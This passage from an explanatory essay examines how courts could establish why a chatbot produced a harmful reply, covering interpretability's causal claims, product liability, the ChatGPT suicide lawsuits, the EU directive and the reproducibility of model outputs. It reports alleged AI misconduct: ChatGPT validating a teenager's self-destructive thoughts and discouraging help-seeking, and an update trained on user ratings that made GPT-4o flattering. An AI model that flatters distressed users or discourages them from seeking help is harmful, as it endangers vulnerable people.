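An expert can also choose a sound explanation and then claim too much for it. Joshi and colleagues separate causal claims into three levels. Applied to R, they would be:

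- **Association:** flattery readings tend to be high before discouraging replies.
- **Intervention:** suppressing flattery makes discouraging replies rarer across a set of conversations.
- **Counterfactual:** suppressing flattery at turn 60 would have changed R.

The lawsuit is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. Most interpretability experiments measure associations or average effects of interventions. Evidence at these lower levels does not by itself support a counterfactual claim.

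Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes further than their methods. Roughly half of the claims (47 to 54 percent, depending on how they counted conventional phrases) could be read as saying more about causation than the method supported. For example, researchers often write that a model "encodes" something when they have shown only that a probe can read it from the activations. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating this figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable, since it measures wording and they scored "may encode" as if it were "encodes". A lawyer who quotes a paper's abstract to a jury will still be relying on its wording.

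A second audit, from May 2026, looked for the assumptions behind causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, define these as the conditions that must hold for a result to support the claim. A patching experiment, for instance, assumes that the patch did not work through a normally unused route. One coder scored ten papers:

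| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section stating its assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it report a test that could prove its claim false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it separate success scores from evidence of cause? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A success score might measure how closely a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, which all 85 XOR circuits did perfectly. The coder also found that eight abstracts implied a causal claim and two made one outright, but none named a basis for it. The two papers that separated success scores from evidence were both critiques of existing methods, and one was Makelov and colleagues' paper on patching.

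Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. In their follow-up on 30 papers, the coders found no dedicated section on assumptions, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section would not appear.

They propose that any paper making a causal claim should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
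2. Name the strategy that connects the evidence to the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. That risk may be smaller in a lawsuit, because an opposing expert has a strong incentive to test every assumption listed.

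### How experts could narrow the choice

Some explanations that seem to conflict are compatible. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can study the same organism through its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. Similarly, "the model flattered the user" and "these attention heads copied from the note" could both be correct descriptions of R. This does not resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

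When explanations do conflict, experts need a way to compare them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They recommend explanations that make testable predictions, succeed on data their authors have not seen, and are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to fit each new result. They also value simplicity, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so experts cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

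Agreement between independent methods is better evidence than a high score on one. If deleting the note, patching its influence and tracing the computation all identify the same cause, a flaw in one method is less likely to explain the result. But agreement is only useful evidence if the methods could have produced different results. Two patching experiments that both work through the same unused route will agree because they share that flaw.

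Experts could also register their predictions before running a new test. For example, one expert might believe that the model flattered the user, and the other that it repeated the gist of the note. They could keep the note but rewrite turn 59 so that the user clearly hopes to hear that ringing the crisis line is a good idea. The first expert would predict that the model now encourages the call, and the second that it still discourages it. If discouraging replies fell from 12 percent to 1 percent, the result would count against the second expert's explanation. That expert could add an exception to the explanation, but the court would know that the exception was added after the result.

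This kind of test can be more useful for a chatbot than for the XOR network. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every surviving explanation already gives the right output for all of them. A chatbot can be given countless different conversations, so explanations that fit the recorded one may make different predictions about another. The test conversation must still be similar enough to the original to be informative about R, and the experts may also disagree about whether it is.

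If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. That may be enough for some legal questions. If every remaining explanation predicts that R would have been unlikely without the stored note, the experts can agree that the note mattered even if they disagree about what happened inside the network.

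## The view that a court can decide without knowing why the model wrote it

If experts cannot settle on one explanation of R, a plaintiff's lawyer could argue that the court doesn't need one. Companies are liable for what they did, such as choosing a design, leaving out a warning or making a false statement, and the transcript proves what the chatbot wrote. Diners who were served spoiled chicken can win a case against the restaurant without finding out which cook left it on the counter.

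The argument is strongest when the claim concerns a safeguard outside the model. Suppose the family says the service should have had software to detect the message at turn 59, end the conversation and display a crisis line number. The model's reasons for writing R would be irrelevant, because the software would have prevented R whether the note, the message at turn 15, the training or chance produced it. The family would have to prove that the safeguard was feasible, that it would have detected the message, and that the user would then have acted differently.

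California's product liability law is consistent with this approach. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify the design. Neither test requires anyone to explain a network's internal steps, but both require the plaintiff to prove that the design caused the injury.

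Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may test this view in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a group of coordinated cases managed by Judge Ethan Schulman. The group began with twelve cases in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

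Coordination lets one judge oversee the preparation of all the cases, but each can still have its own trial. Much of the evidence about GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first eight cases, should be useful in many of them, though the conversations and people differ in each. In papers filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing those eight would require testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

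The lawyers blame these features of ChatGPT:

- a memory that keeps intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy
- a strong tendency to agree with users and affirm their emotions
- a design that prolongs conversations
- constant availability, which allows the chatbot to replace human relationships

All eight plaintiffs claim that OpenAI sold a defective design and failed to warn people about it. They bring both claims under negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and under strict liability, which does not. In four of the cases, the families also allege that OpenAI violated a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The lawyers say all eight cases involve the same version of GPT-4o, though it is difficult to determine which version produced each conversation.

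The first of these lawsuits concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. The *Complaint* (2025), filed by his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, alleges that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." It alleges that ChatGPT validated whatever he expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts, because OpenAI had designed it to. If his parents can prove this from the company's own documents and many similar conversations, they may not need an expert to explain any one reply. Their *First Amended Complaint* again alleges both a defective design and a failure to warn.

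Public officials have brought claims that depend even less on one conversation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over allegedly deceptive safety claims and over models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A court can decide whether a company misled the public about safety by comparing the company's statements with what it knew at the time. A harmful conversation may illustrate a gap between them, but the state does not have to explain what produced the conversation.

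### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review. If Judge Schulman agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims but continue with their negligence claims.

Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service. The main California decision Ayanian cites for this was about taxing software delivered on punch cards, so it is weak authority on chatbots that allegedly injure people.

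More recent decisions have differed on whether software is a product. In Jacobs v. Meta (2023), a California trial court found Facebook more like a service than a product and dismissed a negligent design claim. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother claimed that her son died by suicide because of his interactions with a chatbot. A federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of her claims because she had objected to specific design features. In lawsuits over social media and teenagers, another federal court examined the platforms' functions individually instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product.

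A company can also be liable for careless design even if it sells a service. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to blame a chatbot's features instead of its words. This may also help them against two other defences. In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive, but the court was not prepared to accept this at that stage. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. But a plaintiff who blames a feature must connect it to the harm, which may require explaining the model's behaviour.

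### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines in November 2025. It said that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to a report in Claims Journal (2025). OpenAI gave several reasons:

- He had told ChatGPT that he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.
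- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, who ignored him.

Most of this concerns whether the chatbot's replies led him to act, so a complete explanation of why the model wrote each reply would not establish whether he would have died without them.

The earlier risk factors do not defeat the claim by themselves. California judges instruct jurors to compensate an injured person for harm the defendant caused, even if a healthier person would not have suffered it. OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that ChatGPT did not contribute substantially to his death, or that he would have died anyway. Evidence of long-standing suicidal thoughts might support OpenAI's case, but it might also support the family's argument that he was especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agreed with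 him.

Anyone with the transcript can count the referrals to help, but the count does not show what effect they had. The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory" crisis resources and then continued to provide harmful information. They also quote a reply that discouraged their son from leaving a sign of his intentions for his family to find. He and ChatGPT exchanged thousands of messages, so a hundred referrals could have been frequent or rare at the moments that mattered most. Interpretability research might explain why one reply contained a referral and another did not, but it could not show whether he would have followed a better referral.

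The account of people ignoring him also comes from what he told ChatGPT. His relatives may remember those weeks differently, and jurors would have to decide whom to believe.

OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as TechSpot reports, and pointed out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In California, misuse of a product is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Millions of people bring personal problems to chatbots, so OpenAI would find it difficult to show that a distressed teenager's messages were unforeseeable.

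Both sides treat the transcript as central evidence. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selectively from chats that "require more context". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out many relevant circumstances.

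The dispute could be different in the case of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that he had no history of mental health issues and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. It also alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the family proves this, OpenAI could not rely on earlier risk factors as it does in Raine, and more of the argument might concern ChatGPT's replies.

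His father told reporters that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). A complete transcript would show who introduced these ideas and whether ChatGPT ever challenged them. That could help a jury decide what influence the conversations had, even if nobody can explain why the model kept returning to the subject.

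Other lawsuits concern people whom a user harmed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. In a case over a murder and suicide, OpenAI wanted a federal court to wait for the coordinated California proceedings. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that those proceedings would resolve the federal case. In both cases, the plaintiffs have to connect the chatbot's words to an attack by somebody else.

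### Suicide as an intervening cause

A developer may argue that a user's own decision broke the chain of causation between the chatbot's words and the death. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. It frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability even though the wrongdoer's conduct contributed to the harm.

The leading California decision on suicide is Tate v. Canonica (1960), in which a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband. The Court of Appeal held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable without proof of an uncontrollable impulse, as long as the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

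The negligence rule is hard for families to satisfy. In Corales v. Bennett (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied it to the suicide of a student whom a school official had disciplined, and ruled against his family. In a case about a long series of chatbot conversations, a developer might cite evidence of planning to argue that the person remained in control. The family's psychiatrist might answer that planning is compatible with a severe mental illness that the conversations caused or made worse. Neither argument depends on how the model works.

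Families may try to avoid the rule by alleging intentional conduct, and some already accuse OpenAI of deliberately encouraging suicide. They would need evidence of what the company or its staff intended. A probe that detected something like manipulation in GPT-4o's activations would not prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to harm a user.

The families may also argue that OpenAI had a duty to prevent a user's suicide. Hospitals can be liable for failing to protect patients in their care from suicide, since that is one of the dangers they are supposed to guard against. But the California Supreme Court refused to impose such a duty on church counsellors in Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), and OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those counsellors. The families would reply that they accuse ChatGPT of making matters worse, not only of failing to help. It is also less clear how the rule about uncontrollable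 impulses applies to strict product liability, since the rule developed in cases about people's conduct.

### Cases about a single event

Courts and juries have decided cases about a single chatbot exchange, or a single failure of a complex machine, without a full explanation of what happened inside the system. The plaintiffs won when they could prove what the system did and connect it to a loss.

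The simplest example is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. It incorrectly replied that he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

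To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that he reasonably relied on it and that he lost money as a result. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had said, and the tribunal accepted his evidence that he would not have flown at short notice if he had known he would pay full fare. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but this made no difference because the airline was responsible for the accuracy of everything on its website.

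In Walters v. OpenAI, radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist asking about a real lawsuit that Walters was accused of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds, each sufficient on its own. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the reply as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and that he had suffered no damage because the journalist quickly established that the accusation was false and never published it.

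The court did not need to know why ChatGPT invented the embezzlement. An explanation would not have helped Walters, because the only person who received the statement did not believe it. The court also rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a chatbot it knew could make mistakes. A family in California could face a similar objection if it offered a shocking transcript but no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently.

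Toyota's unintended-acceleration cases are closer to the problem with R. Drivers reported that their cars sped up by themselves, and a 2011 NASA investigation did not find an electronic cause. In October 2013, a federal judge in California considered the case of Ida St. John, whose Camry crashed in Georgia. Her experts could not identify the exact software fault that caused the crash, but the judge let the case go to trial because a jury could infer a defect from the experts' evidence about the throttle software and the circumstances of the crash.

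Later that month, an Oklahoma jury decided Bookout v. Toyota. Jean Bookout's Camry had sped out of control in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. A software expert, Michael Barr, testified that flaws in the car's code could open the throttle and disable its safeguards, possibly without leaving any trace. He found no record of that happening in her car. The jury also heard about skid marks suggesting she had been trying to stop. It awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before it could set punitive damages.

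A similar inference would be weaker for R. If a car speeds up while the driver is braking, something has gone wrong, and a jury can work through a short list of possible causes. A chatbot produces harmful and helpful replies by the same process. A defective feature might have caused R, but so might the user's request at turn 15, and difficulty proving one cause does not change how likely the other is. The Toyota plaintiffs also had to persuade jurors that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal. The equivalent for R would be evidence that the user's messages did not produce it.

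Benavides v. Tesla shows how useful a record can be. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

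In August 2025, a federal jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. Florida's standard instructions require that a defect contribute substantially to the loss and that the loss would not have happened without it. The jurors could find this even though the driver had made a serious mistake. The recovered data helped them reconstruct what the car had registered and done, which is much easier than explaining why a neural network produced a particular output.

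For R, the comparable records would be the assembled context and the logs of any safety software. If the logs showed that the service had flagged the message at turn 59 as a sign of crisis and then let the conversation continue, the family could build much of its case on that fact. The Raines similarly allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped it.

### New rules in Europe

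The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses the difficulty of proof. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even if people use it over the internet, so a developer could not avoid the directive by describing a chatbot as a service. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

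Suppose the user in the invented conversation lives in Lisbon and the chatbot goes on the market in January 2027. The family would first have to present enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the logs, the system prompt and the results of safety tests, with protection for trade secrets. It could also require the developer to present that evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the developer refused to disclose the evidence, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective.

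The family would normally still have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive relaxes this burden in several situations. A court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the family has established a defect, the court must presume causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

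The presumption most relevant to R applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The family then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The directive's introduction gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. It adds that the claimant does not have to explain what makes the system complex.

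A developer can rebut any of these presumptions, which might make interpretability more useful to defendants. For example, a replay might show that discouraging replies were equally common with and without the stored note. The family would need this sort of experiment in California to prove that the memory feature contributed to R, while in Lisbon the developer might need it to prove that the feature did not.

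European courts may still have to decide whether the directive covers harmful advice, because its introduction excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper's health tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it had a painful reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that R is also just information. The family would answer that a person wrote the newspaper's tip, whereas the chatbot's software generated R in response to one user's messages.

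It is also uncertain how far a presumption of causation would extend when the damage depends on a person's decision. A court might readily presume that a defective memory feature contributed to R but still look closely at whether R led the user not to seek help.

### When a claim blames a particular feature

How much a family has to prove beyond a clear transcript depends on what it alleges. If it alleges that a feature was defective, it has to connect that feature to the harm.

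| What the family says was wrong | What the transcript could show | What the family would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The service had no safeguard to end conversations with users in crisis | The conversation continued after turn 59 | The safeguard would have worked, and the user would have acted differently |
| The developer falsely claimed that the chatbot was safe for people in distress | R was not a safe reply | The user or a relative relied on the claim |
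| The memory feature was defective | The chatbot discouraged the user from seeking help | The stored note contributed to R, and R contributed to the harm |
| The developer trained the chatbot too heavily on users' ratings | R agreed with what the user had said at turn 15 | This training contributed to R, and R contributed to the harm |

A court can mostly ignore the model's internal workings if the case is about a missing safeguard or a false claim, but if it is about memory or training, somebody has to explain at least part of why the model wrote R.

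The invented replay results show what can happen if nobody investigates why the model wrote what it did. Turning off memory made discouraging replies much rarer, but restoring the weights from before the update made little difference. A jury that had read the transcript and some worrying emails about training on users' ratings might reasonably have blamed the training, but it would probably have been wrong, at least about turn 60. The memory feature would have been the better target, which nobody could have learned from the transcript.

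Developers could also defend themselves by arguing that if their own engineers cannot connect a feature to a reply, the family cannot either. An article in the National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative AI system chooses certain words. The article suggests that design-defect law may fit such products poorly, because no specific piece of programming leads directly to a specific output.

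That argument goes too far, because engineers who cannot trace the computation may still be able to turn off a feature and measure the difference. The developer is usually best placed to do this. But a California court cannot simply presume the connection, the way a European court sometimes can. A family in California would be wise to plead the missing safeguard alongside the defective memory feature, so that the whole case does not fail if the experts cannot rerun the conversation.

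## Whether the same model can be run again

An expert who reruns the invented conversation may not get the same result, because the same model can give different replies to the same input (nondeterminism) and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since that evening (version drift). Nondeterminism makes it hard to reproduce R word for word, but the expert can still rerun the conversation many times and count the replies that are like R. Version drift is more serious, because even thousands of runs on a different model may not show what the original would have done.

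### The seed behind the draw

Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling, and even sampling is less random than it looks. Software generates the draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws every time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the method that most current serving software uses. It adds some random noise to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total:

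chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise the seed produces for that token, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The logarithm of a token's probability can be used as its score.

In the toy example about calling a sister, "Please" had a probability of 0.8 and "Don't" had 0.2, which gives scores of −0.22 and −1.61. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "Please" and 1.6 for "Don't". Adding the noise to the scores gives −0.12 and −0.01, so the user gets "Don't", which has the higher total. If the service saved the seed, an expert could repeat this calculation and show how the noise led to the less likely word.

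At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The same input should then give the same text every time, but on most services it does not.

### Why other people's messages change the result

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

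- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds up

Real chips keep more digits, but they also add up thousands of numbers to produce a single value inside a network.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained what changes the order. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, on a chip with many parallel cores. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. A single core adding the three numbers above gets 100. If two cores share the sum, one might hold the 100 while the other adds the two small numbers, and the combined result is 101. The number of other people using a chatbot can therefore affect the reply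 one user receives, even though none of their messages enter that user's context.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to the other requests a server is handling at the same time, rather than to cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers had often assumed. When it ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit. A server given exactly the same set of requests would normally produce the same outputs too, but users can't control what other people send. LMSYS, which develops a widely used serving program, gives the same explanation in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

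Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that one chip's default software gave varying results even when it processed a single request alone, so batches are not the only cause. In one run, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which was enough to swap the top two candidates and change the rest of the text.

Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

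At temperature zero, a tiny change in a score can decide which word appears, but under ordinary sampling it only shifts the odds slightly. If two tokens have equal scores at temperature 1, a change of 0.125 in one score moves the split from 50–50 to about 53–47. Small shifts like this, in both directions, should have little effect on a measured rate of 12 percent, so the 80 texts would be weak evidence for a developer who argued that nobody can test its chatbot after the event. The shifts would matter more to an expert trying to reproduce R itself. In the toy example, "Don't" won by 0.11, so a change of 0.125 could have reversed the result even with the right seed.

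### What repeatable replies cost

A service that always adds numbers in the same order runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later measurements vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch slowed by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) found speed losses of up to 74 percent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 34 percent for one widely used program and calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem".

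Qi and colleagues have since reduced the extra running time to almost nothing in some conditions. Their method gives a protected request the same fixed space in every batch, whatever other requests the batch contains. When the other requests changed, two runs of the same request produced the same text in only 53 percent of comparisons with ordinary batching, but in all comparisons with fixed spaces. One version of the method took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards, and the guarantee holds only while the hardware, software, numerical precision and batch size stay the same.

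It is therefore becoming harder for a developer to argue that repeatable replies are too expensive, at least for conversations that its own systems flag as risky. *LLM-42* suggests that cost may be why companies have mostly kept repeatable serving for debugging and verification. Repeatable serving doesn't help with conversations that took place before a service adopted it.

### Checking that the weights are the right ones

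If the developer gives the family's expert a set of weights and says that they produced R, the expert can check this claim against the transcript. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the expert feeds the recorded text through the model and computes which token the model would have chosen at each position with the original seed. The check always continues from the recorded text, so one mismatch does not affect the comparisons after it.

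When the provider had used the model it claimed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The method also detected a model with heavily compressed weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. If the chatbot's 30 replies in the invented conversation averaged 150 tokens, the expert would have 4,500 tokens to test. Smaller differences are harder to find. For one model, the researchers struggled to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the two sides used different chips.

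Checking a reply is easier than regenerating it. If each of R's 150 tokens independently had that same 98 percent chance of matching, the chance of regenerating all of R would be about 5 percent, even with the right seed.

If the service did not save the seed, the expert can still compare candidate versions. For versions A and B and a transcript of n tokens, the comparison is:

ratio = [P_A(t₁) × … × P_A(tₙ)] / [P_B(t₁) × … × P_B(tₙ)]

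Each probability depends on everything that came before that token. If version A gives the recorded tokens probabilities that are on average 0.2 percent higher than version B's, the whole set of replies, at 4,500 tokens, is about 8,000 times as likely under A. The calculation assumes that the expert has the full context and that one of the two candidates is the right version. If the stored note about counsellors is missing, both versions will seem to predict the replies badly, and the comparison may favour the wrong one.

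Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such checks need the weights, the full context and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. A court can order the developer to produce them if they still exist.

Cryptographers are working on proofs that would not require anyone to hand over the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider publicly commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that FlashProve doesn't check sampling and that by default each proof covers only one token.

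Solberg's own system covers a whole reply, including the random draws made from the seed. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The system works only for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and that version's most likely token matches the original model's at only 86 percent of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to apply to what users read. The proofs also leak information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open models.

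Song's design leaves ordinary serving unchanged and checks random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens of every reply and still pass. These checks would be enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but in a dispute over R they would leave up to 74 of the 150 tokens in doubt.

It takes less computation to have the hardware sign a record of each reply. In *KNOX* (2026), the signature ties the output to the input and to a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. Song objects that everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Any of these systems would show the family which model wrote R but not why, and only if the service had been using the system that evening.

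### GPT-4o was several models

Version drift is easy to miss because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation, so that the system that caused the harm no longer exists in the same form. OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how quickly this can happen:

| Date | Change |
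|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 20 November 2024, 29 January 2025 and 27 March 2025 | OpenAI updates the GPT-4o that ChatGPT uses |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT starts to draw on all of a user's past chats, first for paying users |
| 25 April 2025 | An update makes GPT-4o noticeably more flattering |
| 27 April 2025 | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI restores the previous version |
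| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which returns for paying users within days |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

OpenAI said in May 2025 that the flattery update had used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. It had also seen stored memories make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. User ratings and stored memories are two of the suspected causes of R, so a lawyer would want to show the episode to a jury.

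But Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have caused anything ChatGPT wrote to him, though it may show how carefully OpenAI tested its models. His parents would have to show that the versions he used were already defective. He started using ChatGPT in September 2024, so his conversations span at least three updates. Replaying them on the 25 April version could make ChatGPT look more dangerous than the product he used, and replaying them on a later, corrected version could make it look safer.

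In a petition that San Francisco Superior Court later ruled on, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the Judicial Council of California a simpler account. They wrote that the eight cases involve the same product and "the same version of that product", with deaths and other harms that arose in or after April 2025. This was a reasonable argument for coordination, since the judge had to decide whether the cases had enough in common. The lawyers also had little information, because no party had yet started to obtain evidence from the other side. But "GPT-4o" is far too broad a description for a replay.

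Allan Brooks had his long conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. He and Adam Raine may therefore have talked to the same weights, at least in Adam's last two weeks. But the system prompt and the memory software might have differed, and only OpenAI's records could show whether they did.

Outside researchers cannot easily run the same version themselves. The last dated version of GPT-4o for text that OpenAI offered to developers was from November 2024. Developers could also use a label that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was running, but the label moved with each update, and OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026.

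### Changes that leave the weights alone

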